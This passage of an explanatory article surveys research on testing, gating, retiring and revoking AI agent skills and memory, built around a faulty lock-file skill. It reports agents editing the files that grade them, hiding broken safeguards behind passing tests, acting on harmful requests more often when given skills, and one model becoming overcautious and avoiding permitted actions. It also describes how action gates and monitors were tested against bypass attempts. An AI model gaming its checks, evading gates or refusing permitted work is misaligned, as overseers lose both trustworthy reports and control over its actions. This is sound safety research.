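When SkillDetonate missed a real attack, it was usually because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out, which left nothing to observe. Other attacks needed a server or an account that the sandbox did not have, and a few ran out of time. Pandey and colleagues also ran almost all of their marketplace skills in a sandbox, mostly once each. Half of the skills could run operating-system commands, but the agent did so in only about one in twelve runs. Even those runs are hard to interpret, because in a smaller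 set that was also run without the skill, the agent still ran commands every time. A safety test therefore needs paired runs with and without the skill, just as a performance test does.

SkillDetonate would probably pass the lock-file skill. The skill sends no data and writes only in the release folder, which the operator has to approve because the agent works there. An otherwise empty sandbox also has no second deployment for the skill to interrupt.

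To expose the fault, the tester has to start another deployment in the sandbox and let it begin converting a database. After the run, the tester should check whether a live process lost its lock, whether two processes wrote to the database at the same time, and whether the data are intact.

### Testing with the memory and skills in use

A fresh sandbox also lacks the agent's history, so testing there can miss skills that are harmful only in combination with what the agent remembers. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user's request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up led agents to act on high-stakes tasks without checking. A legitimate repair to a software test led them to hide broken safeguards behind passing tests. *The Memory Trap* used mostly one family of models and short scenarios designed to bring out such effects, so its results show that the problem exists but not how common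 it is.

The lock-file skill could fail in this way even after a repair. Suppose an engineer adds a step that makes the agent ask a person before deleting any lock less than an hour old. The agent asks when it runs in an empty sandbox, but in real use it may also retrieve a note that the user does not want questions during clean-ups, and delete the lock without asking.

*SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark of how much skills improve performance, runs every skill condition with memory switched off and again with memory switched on. The same design would suit a safety test. Let u be the percentage of runs with an unsafe action. Its first subscript is 1 if the agent has the skill and 0 if not, and its second does the same for memory. The extra harm from combining them is then:

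I = u₁₁ − u₁₀ − u₀₁ + u₀₀

Suppose the agent acts unsafely in 2% of runs with neither the skill nor the memory, 3% with only the skill, 4% with only the memory, and 25% with both. Then I is 25 − 3 − 4 + 2, or 20 percentage points. Testing the skill without the memory would have shown an increase of one point, and the skill would have passed.

Each run with memory should start from the same saved copy of that memory, and the tester should discard whatever the agent adds. Otherwise the first run changes the conditions for the second. The copy should come from an agent that has been working for some time, and the tester should repeat the test as the memory grows.

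Other skills can have the same effect as memory. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs in which one skill only finds things and the other acts on what the first finds. The rate of harm was close to zero when the agent had only one of the skills and 33.6% when it had both. In another test, agents decided whether to approve risky requests. Advisory comments from a second skill raised the approval rate from 15.7% to 27.0%, although the comments gave no permission.

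The researchers write the risk of a sequence of skills as r = a · q, where a is the chance that the agent follows the sequence and q is the chance of harm if it does. Tests of single skills measure neither a nor q. They chose sequences that could go wrong, so their rates do not apply to an ordinary library. Nobody can test every combination in a large library, but an operator can use the logs to find skills the agent often retrieves together and test those.

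A skill may also make an agent more likely to carry out requests it should refuse. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three benchmarks, with and without harmless skills. The skills raised accuracy on ordinary tasks by an average of 10.3 points, and raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action by the same amount. Skills written by experts had a similar effect.

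Agents acted unsafely in 53.4% of cases with skills that matched the request, 43.4% with random skills from the same collection, and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length, so length alone does not explain the increase. The useful instructions in a skill evidently help the agent with harmful requests too.

Zhang and colleagues also compared how the agent handled each request with and without skills. Of the 151 harmful requests it handled safely without skills, 50 led to an unsafe action with them. In 24 of those 50, the agent failed to achieve the harmful goal, so a tester who counted only completed harm would have missed them. These counts match the results for one model, Qwen3-30B, and may differ for others.

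When another model revised the skills over 100 steps, using only feedback from harmless tasks, accuracy rose by a further 9.6 points and the unsafe rate by a further 4.9 points. A safety test of the first version therefore doesn't show that later versions are safe.

They then added a guard that checks each action the agent proposes before it takes effect. The guard lowered the unsafe rate by 23.8 to 46.2 points, depending on the benchmark, and the agents kept some of their gain in accuracy. On the household benchmark, where agents with skills had acted unsafely in 71% of cases on average, even the largest reduction would leave about one case in four unsafe.

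### Governing authority instead of learning

Such a guard does not need to know which skill led to an action. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) builds a rival approach on this idea. It argues that an operator should let the agent learn anything and govern only its authority, meaning the effects it may have on the world.

The operator first writes a document stating what the agent is for, what it must never do and which effects it may have. The system computes a cryptographic fingerprint of this document every time it starts, so anyone can check that the limits have not changed. The agent's memory, skills and weights are not part of the document and can change freely.

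The central requirement is the *write-set rule*, which restricts what a component may write to. Nothing the agent learns may alter the limits, the program that enforces them, or the store of the operator's signatures. Learned components can only propose actions, and every proposal must pass a gate. The agent may tighten its own limits, but loosening them requires the operator's signature, which also changes the fingerprint.

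The gate judges an action by its effect and ignores the name the agent gives it. If an agent labels an edit "update value" but the edit changes the file that grades its work, the gate treats it as tampering with a test. Let L be the set of effects that the operator permits, and let A(x) be the gate's estimate of every effect that x could have. Then:

the gate allows x only if A(x) ⊆ L

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. A new skill has to meet the same condition before it enters the library. So does any combination of skills, because two permitted effects can produce a third that the operator forbids. One skill may read a password and another may send messages, but together they could send the password out. For skill s followed by skill t, the estimate has to include I(s, t), the effects that arise only from combining them:

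A(s then t) ⊇ A(s) ∪ A(t) ∪ I(s, t)

Qin and colleagues give a reason not to rely on the agent's own judgement instead. They let small models write a general rule from their past refusals and then gave them new tasks. For one model, Mistral-7B, forbidden proposals fell from 34% to 0%, but they also fell to 0% when the reasons in the refusal records were shuffled among the tasks. In a further test, the model's own rule made it needlessly avoid 26% of permitted actions. The model had become more cautious in general rather than learning the operator's rule. With only seven new tasks per model, the reductions were not statistically significant.

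### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem limits the chance that the agent ever exceeds its authority. Over a run with n checks at the gate:

Pr(at least one action has an effect outside L) ≤ δ_check(n) + δ_bypass + δ_forgery

The proof starts from the only three ways a forbidden effect can occur: the gate underestimates an action, an action goes around the gate, or someone replaces the limits or forges a signature without detection. The three terms bound the chances of these failures, so the chance that at least one happens is at most their sum. The write-set rule prevents learning from affecting any of the three, so even badly mistaken lessons change only what the agent proposes.

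The result is only as good as the gate's estimates. If each check had an independent one in 10,000 chance of letting a forbidden effect through, there would be a 63% chance of at least one failure in 10,000 checks. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to estimate the effects of arbitrary commands and programs, and that no method can do this in every case. Their solution is to restrict the agent to a narrower set of actions whose effects a monitor can trace.

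Under a second theorem, the skill library can grow without limit while the agent's authority stays the same. The theorem applies only if every basic operation has a certified estimate and every skill is a program made only of sequences, choices and loops with a fixed maximum length. A SKILL.md file written in English does not qualify, so the operator cannot rely on the theorem to admit the lock-file skill, although the gate would still check each action the agent took.

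In tests on software tasks, two small models without a gate tried to edit the file used to grade them in 27% and 31% of runs. The gate blocks such edits by design, so none went through when it was in place. A more informative test used 32 attempts to get a forbidden effect past the gate. A filter based on names let 75% of them through, while a monitor that traced which files a program opened blocked them all.

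That zero is weaker evidence than 32 independent attempts would give, because the attempts were eight methods, each applied to four kinds of effect, and the results were the same for all four kinds. It is also weaker because some of the methods had beaten earlier monitors before the researchers built the final one. The monitor currently does not follow other programs that the first program starts.

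### Harm within granted authority

The lock-file accident is consistent with the theorem, because all of the skill's effects are in L and the gate allows them. The theorem limits which kinds of effect an agent can have, but not the damage a permitted effect can do at the wrong moment.

Memory can cause the same kind of harm. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored preference can silently set the defaults of a tool call. An agent with a stored preference for the production server could send a permitted command to the wrong machine without a change in its authority, unless the operator has set separate limits for each machine.

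The best reply comes from a companion article on robots that keep learning, *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026). It concedes that an operator can set limits so tight that the agent becomes less useful, or so loose that they prevent little. It argues that the design at least puts the limits in a document that people can inspect and change on the record. After an accident, a signed log shows which limits were in force when the agent acted. The operator can also restore an earlier approved set of limits.

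That reply is partly right, because a mistaken limit in one document is easier to find than a mistaken assumption in one of a thousand skills. But in this case the document would contain nothing obviously wrong. Returning to an earlier version would not help if every version granted the same permissions, and correcting the limits would not restore the database.

The framework allows a more precise answer, although Qin and colleagues do not discuss this case. The gate estimates an action's effect in its current context, so an operator could define "delete the lock of a live process" as a separate effect and forbid it. The gate would then have to check, at the moment of deletion, whether the process was still running, possibly on another machine.

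The strictest version of the gate checks each step as it happens and stops at the first forbidden one, but doesn't undo the earlier steps. If the operator had forbidden only a second deployment during a conversion, the agent would already have deleted the lock by the time the gate stopped it, and another deployment could then start without waiting.

A limit of this kind would protect the database from every skill, including those agents have not yet written, whereas repairing the lock-file skill fixes only that skill. But someone has to know that live locks are a danger before writing the limit, and would probably find out by testing the skill or investigating an accident, so the authority approach cannot replace checks on learning. It works best for harms that an operator can name in advance, such as sending out passwords or editing the tests that grade the agent.

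Qin and colleagues consider learned judgement and behavioural tests useful, but not a sufficient basis for authority. They disclose that they built the systems they use as examples. They know of no trial that has followed one agent through its whole working life with and without such limits, so how much the limits reduce an agent's usefulness is still unknown.

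## Deciding when to suspend, repair or retire a skill

A skill that passed every test at admission can still fail later, and the operator then has to decide how much evidence justifies acting. Waiting for more evidence can let a faulty skill do more damage, but acting on a few chance failures can remove a useful one. Suspension is easy to reverse, so it needs less evidence than retirement, as long as the agent can work without the skill or ask a person in the meantime.

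### Evidence that calls for action

The right first response depends on what has happened.

| Evidence | First response | What to find out next |
|---|---|---|
| A safety incident, such as the half-converted database | Suspend the skill at once for every agent that uses it | Whether the skill contributed, and under what conditions |
| A changed environment | Suspend if the change affects a step that deletes, overwrites or sends something; otherwise retest | Which of the skill's assumptions no longer hold |
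| A user's rejection | Suspend if the user reports damage or withdraws permission; otherwise log it | Whether the fault lies in the skill or in this use of it |
| Falling success | Keep the skill in use and collect more results | Whether tasks without the skill are also going worse |

One ruined database is reason enough to suspend the lock-file skill the same day, because waiting for statistics would mean letting it ruin more. Delay also lets the fault spread. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build up skills over a series of tasks, found that once a wrong skill is in the library, agents often repeat its mistake in later tasks.

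Falling success is much weaker evidence because it is often due to chance. A skill whose true success rate is 80% will succeed six times or fewer in ten uses about 12% of the time. An operator who looked at ten recent uses of each of 20 such skills would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one apparent decline. Comparing with tasks the agent did without the skill can help find the cause. If those are also going worse, the cause is probably the model, the tools or the mix of tasks, and suspending the skill will not help.

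Users' rejections are harder to interpret. *From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system, MSCE, in which a correction or rejection lowers a skill's reliability score and may also narrow the conditions under which the skill applies. If only the payments team objects to the lock-file skill, keeping it out of that team's deployments may be enough. But users can be wrong about a skill, just as customers' high ratings for refunds were a poor guide to good service. Unless the user reports damage or withdraws permission, a single rejection should count as one result among many.

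### Two ways to score reliability

MSCE scores each skill by its smoothed success rate:

(passes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a new skill starts with a score of 0.5 and a single result cannot move it to 0 or 1. Skills with high scores enter normal retrieval, while those with low scores stay on probation or go into an archive.

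An operator can instead use the Wilson interval, a standard range of success rates that are compatible with a record. If p is the observed success rate and n the number of trials, its lower end is:

[ p + z²/2n − z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Changing the minus sign before the square root to a plus gives the upper end.

| Record | Smoothed rate | Lower end of 95% interval | Upper end |
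|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Suppose an operator retires every skill that scores below 0.5. A skill with one success in one use would be kept if scored by the smoothed rate (0.67) but retired if scored by the lower end of the interval (0.21). Even a skill with eight successes in ten uses has a lower end just below 0.5. A skill for a failure that occurs twice a year would need two years to reach 0.51, even if all four uses succeeded. Using the lower end would therefore retire skills simply because they are rarely used.

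The smoothed rate has the opposite fault, because it rates skills with few uses too highly. It ranks one success in one use above 60 successes in 100 uses (0.60). The lower end of the confidence interval reverses that order, giving 0.21 for the first skill and 0.50 for the second, which is more sensible for deciding which skill an agent may run unsupervised.

An operator can require the lower end of the interval to be high before letting an agent use a skill without supervision, and retire the skill for poor performance only when the upper end falls below the minimum acceptable success rate. If that minimum is 0.5, a skill that failed the only time it was used, or succeeded in two uses out of ten, would not be retired. It would stay on probation, for example as a suggestion that a person has to approve.

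Both scores react slowly when a tool changes. If a skill with 80 successes in 100 uses then fails five times in a row, its smoothed rate falls only from 0.79 to 0.76. Yet at its old success rate, the chance that five given uses would all fail is about 1 in 3,000. An operator who wants to detect skill drift should therefore score recent results separately or give them more weight.

Neither score accounts for how the agent would have done without the skill. A skill that agents use only for the hardest failures may succeed 40% of the time and still be valuable, if the agents would succeed 20% of the time without it.

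### A rule that protects new skills

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule based on that difference. Their system, TrackRL, manages a skill library while a model trains. The model attempts each task eight times, and TrackRL randomly chooses which attempts receive each retrieved skill. A skill's utility, u, is the success rate with the skill minus the success rate without it, averaged over many comparisons, with more weight given to recent ones.

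A new skill is safe from removal until it has been through ten comparisons. After that, TrackRL removes it as harmful only if:

u + 2·SE(u) < 0

SE(u) is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in u, so the left-hand side is an upper confidence bound on the skill's true effect. Suppose the lock-file skill appears to lower the success rate by 10 points after ten comparisons, with a standard error of 8 points. The upper bound is then −10 + 16, or +6 points, so the skill stays. If the estimate is the same after 40 comparisons, the standard error will be about 4 points and the upper bound about −2, so the skill is removed. In one reported case, TrackRL removed a skill when its utility reached −0.11. It kept another whose utility was only 0.07 after 310 comparisons.

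The protection makes sense for simulated household tasks, where a failure does no harm. A company could not run the lock-file skill on ten sets of live deployments just to gather enough evidence. It could still apply the protection to retirement, as long as a safety incident can suspend a skill at any time.

The rule also removes harmless skills more often than its bound of two standard errors suggests. A useless but harmless skill has roughly a 2% chance of removal at a single check, but TrackRL checks after every training step, which raises that chance. TrackRL permanently removes skills it judges harmful, and it rejects any new skill that closely resembles a removed one. It might therefore never accept a repaired lock-file skill that differed from the old one by a single added check.

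Most skills instead leave TrackRL's library when one of its two collections grows beyond 300 skills. The system then drops skills that have had ten comparisons and have a utility of zero or less, starting with the lowest utility. This rule uses no confidence bound, so it can remove a slightly useful skill that had unlucky results. If no skill qualifies, the collection can exceed 300 for a time, which protects skills still under evaluation. TrackRL also retires skills that the model has absorbed. *Beyond Gain* (2026) recommends a high threshold for this decision and reversible retirement.

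*SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster rule with no confidence bound. Its utility score is a running average of results in which the latest batch counts for 40%. A skill with a score of 0.80 falls to 0.48 after one batch with no successes, and to 0.29 after two. SELM retires a skill when this score drops below a threshold, or when the votes of a model that reviews the traces add up to less than zero. A few hard tasks could therefore cause it to retire a good skill.

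SELM still did well on a spreadsheet benchmark, with 56.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50.4% when retired skills could return under their old names, and to 42.5% when the system stopped testing each new version of the library on separate tasks. Fast retirement can evidently work when combined with other controls. A slower running average did no better, with 55.1% accuracy when the latest batch counted for 20% and 52.4% when it counted for 10%. The same average also influences which skills the agent retrieves, so these figures do not isolate the effect of slower retirement.

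### The costs of removing too much or too little

*Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that a library that only grows fills up with stale and near-duplicate skills, until retrieval gets worse and the agent does less well than it would with no skills. It also warns that retiring skills too readily removes useful ones.

The experiment used Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 short programming problems that the model could not solve reliably, with 60 to learn from and 40 held out for testing. Each version of the system ran three times, for 100 rounds each time. The standard version scores a skill by subtracting its failures from its successes and dividing by its trials. It retires a skill that scores −0.10 or lower after at least 100 trials. It also keeps at most 50 active skills, dropping the lowest scorer when a new skill would exceed that limit.

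| Version | Average change in held-out pass rate, in points | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +32.8 | 50 |
| Skills written but never shown to the agent | +0.2 | 42 |
| Limit raised to 100 skills | +31.7 | 100 |
| Retirement after 20 trials at a score of 0 or lower | −1.9 | 2 |

Eager retirement removed almost the whole library and with it the entire gain of about 33 points. Losing that gain mattered much more than the further loss of 1.9 points, which is less than one problem in 40, although Zhang and colleagues describe the result as active harm.

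They attribute the collapse to acting on too little evidence. But the experiment changed two settings at once, and the second may matter as much. A score of 0 means that the skill succeeded in half of its trials. Without skills, the model passed only about a quarter of these problems, so a skill that raised its success rate from 25% to 45% would score −0.10 and be due for retirement. The standard version would also retire it once it had 100 trials. More data would not correct this, because the rule doesn't measure whether the skill improves on the model's success rate without it. TrackRL avoids this fault by comparing attempts that use the skill with attempts that lack it.

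The evidence for the opposite danger, keeping too many skills, is weaker. *Library Drift* didn't test unlimited accumulation, because every version had both a limit on the number of skills and a way to retire them. Doubling the limit left the average gain about the same but made the results less predictable, with individual runs gaining between 17 and 44 points.

When Zhu and colleagues never removed skills from the library, the success rate with skills fell from 78.1% to 71.9%, or 8 games in 128, which could be chance. When they tested the same models without skills, the rate fell from 72.7% to 53.1%, or 25 games, so the model itself had learned much less when its library was never pruned. The share-price study also supports pruning, since its agent did worse with all the rules it had ever learned than with none.

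The two systems also treat rarely used skills differently. The standard rule in *Library Drift* doesn't retire a skill until it has had 100 trials, which would take 50 years for a skill used twice a year. The size limit can still remove that skill when the library is full. If its only use was a failure, it may be the first removed, because its score is −1, the lowest possible. TrackRL's limit doesn't remove a skill until it has had ten comparisons.

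*Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same system, describes how it limits the damage from a mistake. A retired skill is no longer retrieved, but it stays in the store with its results in case someone wants to reinstate it. The system can also restore the whole library to its best earlier state, but only after the held-out pass rate has been more than 10 points below the best so far for five rounds in a row. With 40 problems, chance alone typically moves the pass rate by about 8 points, so one bad round is weak evidence that the library has got worse.

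### Testing a skill's assumptions

Success rates reveal skill drift only after a skill has failed. Li observes that a skill can remain well formed after a change in its surroundings has made it wrong to follow. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, which tries to detect such changes before the skill fails.

SkillGuard converts a skill's assumptions into *contracts*, each of which states one thing that must be true for the skill to work. It does so in three steps:

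1. A program searches the skill for web addresses, version numbers, file names, settings and similar details. A language model then adds assumptions that the text only implies, such as the expected format of a reply.
2. The model marks each detail as operational if the skill depends on it, or incidental if it does not. A version number in an installation command is operational, while the same number in a comment is incidental.
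3. SkillGuard checks only the operational details, either against a list of known changes or against live sources such as public registries of software packages.

With the strongest of five models, a typical skill produced 22 contracts.

The second step matters most for avoiding false alarms. SkillGuard raised none in 599 test cases where nothing important had changed, although 250 of them contained changes to actual values that did not affect the skill. A method that checked every address and version number raised false alarms in 40% of cases. Given a list of known changes, SkillGuard raised only correct alarms, but it found between 24% and 76% of the relevant changes, depending on the model.

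A study of 49 real skills was a harder test, because SkillGuard had no list of changes and had to find them in live sources. The researchers had recorded beforehand that 22 of the skills were outdated. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly (86% precision), and missed 10 outdated ones. The researchers later decided that the two apparent false alarms were outdated too, but kept the original precision figure.

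An operator can therefore take an alarm from SkillGuard seriously, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a skill is up to date. Of the 35 skills it did not flag, 10 (29%) were out of date. SkillGuard is best at detecting changes to simple values. In the known-change test, with the strongest model, it found every changed address and version number, but only 60% to 67% of changes to settings, data formats and interfaces due for withdrawal.

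### Checking each step as it runs

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) stores each skill as a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. For each step, the notebook contains the purpose, written instructions, checks to run before and after, and code if the step has proved reliable enough.

If a skill's code no longer passes the checks, the agent tries the written instructions. If those also fail, it works from the skill's purpose alone. The system records these attempts and proposes a repair, which enters the library only after a separate test.

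El Hattami and colleagues tested this on simulated websites. They took tasks that had succeeded once and ran them three more times with reworded requests and different starting pages. SKILL.nb still succeeded on 91.7% of them, compared with 76.2% for the next best method. After repair, it recovered 72.9% of the failures, compared with 63.0% and 58.0% for two rival systems. Its regression rate (how often an update breaks something that used to work) was 4.2%, compared with 15.0% and 17.0%.

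The checks seem to account for much of the difference. In a separate test on 258 hard tasks, removing them raised the regression rate from 3.3% to 18.6%. The rate was 12.4% when the system could no longer turn unreliable code back into written instructions.

Another experiment resembles the case of a new deployment tool. The researchers let each system learn on version 15 of GitLab, a website where programmers store and manage code, then tested that learning on version 18. They compared the results with starting fresh on version 18, across 180 tasks.

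| System | Successes after a fresh start | Successes with skills or memories from version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL.nb | 110 | 111 |
| ReasoningBank | 90 | 70 |
| AWM | 88 | 62 |

Old lessons clearly hurt the two competing systems, whose stored memories often relied on details of the old page layout. SKILL.nb's old workflows neither helped nor hurt it, since it did just as well when it started without them. The test covered only one application, and its tasks were far less dangerous than deleting a lock.

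### Repairing a skill or removing it

Repair makes sense when the operator can identify the fault, can test the correction, and would miss the skill if it were retired. Many failures meet these conditions. In *SkillForge* (2026), people classified why skills had been retired during training. The most common reason, at 68% to 78% depending on the environment, was that the skill prescribed its steps in too rigid an order. Such a skill may contain good advice that needs only a looser sequence.

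Knowing exactly what is wrong with a skill makes it much easier to repair. When Fan and colleagues told a model only that a skill was out of date, it repaired 10% of cases in one attempt. It repaired 60% when they described the change and 78% when they gave it the failed contract. The difference between 60% and 78% was not statistically significant, so the benefit may come from any specific description of the change.

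In these figures, a repair counts as successful if the new value appears in the text and the old one is gone. This is a weak test for a dangerous skill, because it would pass a lock-file skill that named the right folder but still deleted the locks of running processes. The model also failed to repair any of the three skills that used an outdated login method, where replacing a value was not enough.

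Repeated repairs can make a skill worse. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes three ways this happens. A repair may skew a general rule towards the latest case. It may fill the skill with details of past tasks, as with one spreadsheet skill that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including corrections for individual cells. It may also overwrite something that worked, as when a fix for one real failure weakened an earlier method of calculating bonuses.

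SKILL.nb deals with this by calculating a repair burden for each skill. For each step, it divides the amount of text that models processed during accepted repairs by a reference amount, and caps the result at 1. The burden is the average over all steps. If the reference is 10,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and the three steps of the lock-file skill have needed 12,000, 2,000 and 0 tokens, the burden is (1 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or 0.4. The system reviews the skill for retirement if its burden exceeds the threshold. The cap keeps one troublesome step from pushing a long skill over the threshold, but the measure leaves out the time that people spend on reviews.

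The system sets its thresholds from past cases and accepts one only if the upper end of a Wilson interval for the share of bad decisions is low enough. It uses the upper end because a small sample can hide a high rate of bad decisions. With no bad decisions in five cases, the true rate could still be as high as 35%, and with none in fifty, about 5% (using a one-sided 95% bound). If there is too little evidence to set a threshold, the system leaves the decision to a review.

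### A new version of the deployment tool

Suppose engineers suspended the lock-file skill after the accident and added a step that checks whether the process that made the lock is still running. The repaired skill passed its tests and went back into use, and now the company installs a new version of its deployment software. The right response depends on what the new version changes.

| Change | What SkillGuard could find | What checks in the style of SKILL.nb would do | Decision |
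|---|---|---|---|
| Lock files move to another folder | The location in the skill is out of date | Find no lock file and stop the deletion | Suspend, correct the location and retest |
| The error message has new wording | The message in the skill is out of date | Nothing, because the agent no longer retrieves the skill | Correct the description and retest |
| A server holds the locks, and there are no lock files | The skill refers to a file that no longer exists | Find no lock file and stop the deletion | Retire the skill and develop a new one |

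Public registries don't cover a company's own software, so SkillGuard would need a list of changes from the team that maintains it. This setup resembles the easier of SkillGuard's two tests, in which it found up to 76% of the relevant changes. The operator should also rerun the skill's held-out tasks on the new version of the software, including one task with a live process.

A success rate is not enough, as the reworded message shows. The agent would stop using the skill, so its record would remain excellent while deployments failed again and nobody marked the skill as broken. A sudden fall in how often agents retrieve a skill is therefore worth its own alert. Zhang and colleagues recommend watching a similar figure for the whole library. In their healthy runs, the agent received a skill in 70% to 80% of tasks, but the share fell to 19% in the run with eager retirement.

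Moving the locks to a server is the most dangerous change. If the code finds no lock file, SKILL.nb usually lets the agent try the written instructions and then work from the purpose alone, which here is to clear a lock that blocks a deployment. The agent might then find the new lock on the server and delete it while its owner is still converting a database. For steps that can destroy data, the operator should switch off this fallback and have the agent ask a person.

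Neither method would have prevented the original accident. The first version of the skill did not mention live processes, so SkillGuard would have had no assumption about them to test, and SKILL.nb can run only the checks that a step contains. Both methods help keep a sound skill reliable when its environment changes, but they depend on earlier tests or an incident to reveal what the skill should have checked from the start.

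## Making a revocation hold

If an operator revokes the lock-file skill by deleting its folder from the skill library, agents can no longer retrieve it by name, but the trace of the first repair is still in the store. There may also be a weekly summary that recommends the method, a copy of the skill in another team's library, last night's backup, and a newer skill that runs the same script. An agent could use any of these to keep applying the method or to write the skill again.

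Making a revocation hold takes five steps. The operator blocks use of the skill, finds its copies and everything agents derived from it, removes or marks each item, tests that the skill cannot return, and keeps a record. Blocking comes first because the search can take days, and agents would otherwise keep deleting locks.

### What deletion leaves behind

Memory systems rarely delete records the way a user would expect. According to Ding and colleagues, the usual approach to forgetting is to rank old records lower in search results, where the right query can still bring them up. Some systems let a user delete a record outright but keep the summaries an agent derived from it.

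*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) compared several ways of deleting a record that an agent had already summarised. Deleting only the record left as much of it recoverable from the summary as deleting nothing did. Recovery fell to zero when the deletion also covered the summary, whether the summary was rewritten from the remaining records, deleted, or replaced with a marker.

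In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, let the memory software summarise the conversation, and deleted the original message. One direct question then recovered the code in about two thirds of cases, because the summary had copied the message word for word. In another test, only the parts of a code survived, in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. A skill may be just as easy to reassemble from steps stored in different places.

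An agent that is already running has further copies of the skill's content. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found that deleting the stored record had no effect on such an agent, because the content survived in its answer, summary, plan and cache. The operator therefore has to restart every agent that has loaded the skill or clear the affected parts of each agent's working state.

Storage software keeps copies too. Deleted rows can remain in a database file, and backups keep everything. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) read the code of the memory system mem0 and found that its delete operation writes the old text into a history table. In their main test, someone with access to all the files could recover 70 of 71 secrets after an ordinary deletion.

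### Blocking use at retrieval

Soft revocation is quick and easy to reverse, but it works only if the software checks whether an item is marked as invalid each time an agent tries to retrieve it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, a study from September 2026, tested whether five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) make this check. The study used revoked company policies, not skills, so its rates do not carry over to a skill library, but a library that does not check its marks would have the same fault.

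In each of nine scenarios, the store held an old record that permitted something harmful and a replacement that prohibited it. Eight scenarios used policies, such as an old one that let a single reviewer approve a deployment, and the ninth used a stored instruction to grant someone access. An agent then received an ordinary question, retrieved records and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Each of nine models ran every scenario ten times.

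In the direct tests, the researchers wrote both records into the stores in the system's own format, with the old one already revoked where the system allowed it. In the indirect tests, they supplied plain text stating that the policy had changed and left the system to work out the rest. Revocation failed in three ways.

| Failure | Where it occurred | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The system never recorded the revocation | cognee, langmem and mem0, in the indirect tests | They stored both policies and marked the old one in none of the nine scenarios |
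| The system recorded it but hid the mark | Zep | It marked the old policy in six of nine scenarios, but returned records without the mark, so no application could filter them |
| The system showed the mark but returned the record anyway | Graphiti, and mem0 with its default filter switched off | They returned the old policy every time and ranked it above the new one |

In the direct tests on Graphiti and mem0, where the researchers could confirm that the mark was in place, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials. Only Graphiti produced unsafe actions in its normal configuration. The researchers had deliberately switched off mem0's filter, and with the filter on, mem0 produced no unsafe actions in these tests. Langmem and cognee also produced none, because they had deleted the old record.

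| Defence | Unsafe actions in 1,620 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 699 | 43.1% |
| Instruction to ignore outdated facts | 603 | 37.2% |
| Check on the action the agent chose | 293 | 18.1% |
| Filter at retrieval | 0 | 0% |

The instruction did little because the agent received the text of the two policies without dates or marks and could not tell which was outdated. One model, Gemma 3, did slightly worse with the instruction. The check on actions did better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies, which an operator might not have.

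The two runs of mem0 are the cleanest evidence for the filter because they used identical data and differed in only one setting. Switching the filter off made 39 of the 81 combinations of model and scenario less safe and none safer. The overall rate of 43.1% is less informative because it ranged from 15% to 60% across models, with no clear relation to their capability. It also ranged from 0% to 94% across scenarios, which the researchers wrote themselves.

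For a skill library, the equivalent of the filter is a check in the software that loads skills. The check should refuse a revoked skill however the agent requests it, whether by search, name or file path. It should also refuse any skill whose status it cannot read.

### A guard for stores without a reliable mark

The same researchers built a guard that sits between the agent and the store and needs no change to either. It first withholds every record the store has marked as revoked. It then checks the remaining records for conflicts and withholds the older record in each conflicting pair.

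To decide whether two texts x and y concern the same subject, the guard compares their sets of content words, W(x) and W(y):

c(x, y) = |W(x) ∩ W(y)| / min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|)

The guard treats two texts as conflicting if c is at least 0.45 and they also contain opposite terms, entirely different numbers, or a different number of negations. "Delete the lock file if the process died" and "Never delete the lock file if the process lives" share four of at least five content words, so c is about 0.8, and only one of them has a negation. The guard would therefore withhold the older note, although both are correct and an agent needs both.

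The guard made this kind of error fairly often, withholding 22 of 132 current records in the indirect tests. On cognee and Graphiti, agents acted unsafely slightly more often with the guard than without it (53 against 44 of 810 trials on cognee, and 83 against 81 on Graphiti). On Zep, the guard caught only 4 of 14 revoked records, and unsafe actions fell from 364 to 315. It did best on mem0, where no unsafe actions remained, compared with 5 or 24 under the ordinary filter, depending on the configuration.

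An earlier version of the guard treated records lower in the search results as older. With one store that supplied no dates, it withheld the new policy and kept the old one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%. When the current version cannot determine which record came first, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An operator should rely on an explicit mark wherever the store can supply one and compare texts only as a fallback.

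### When an agent's notes carry the rule on

A filter removes the revoked record but not what agents wrote while following it. In the test mentioned earlier, where the researchers wrote agents' unsafe decisions directly into the store (Graphiti), the next agent with a related task acted unsafely in 71.6% of runs even with the filter on. Two tasks later, the rate was 83.1%.

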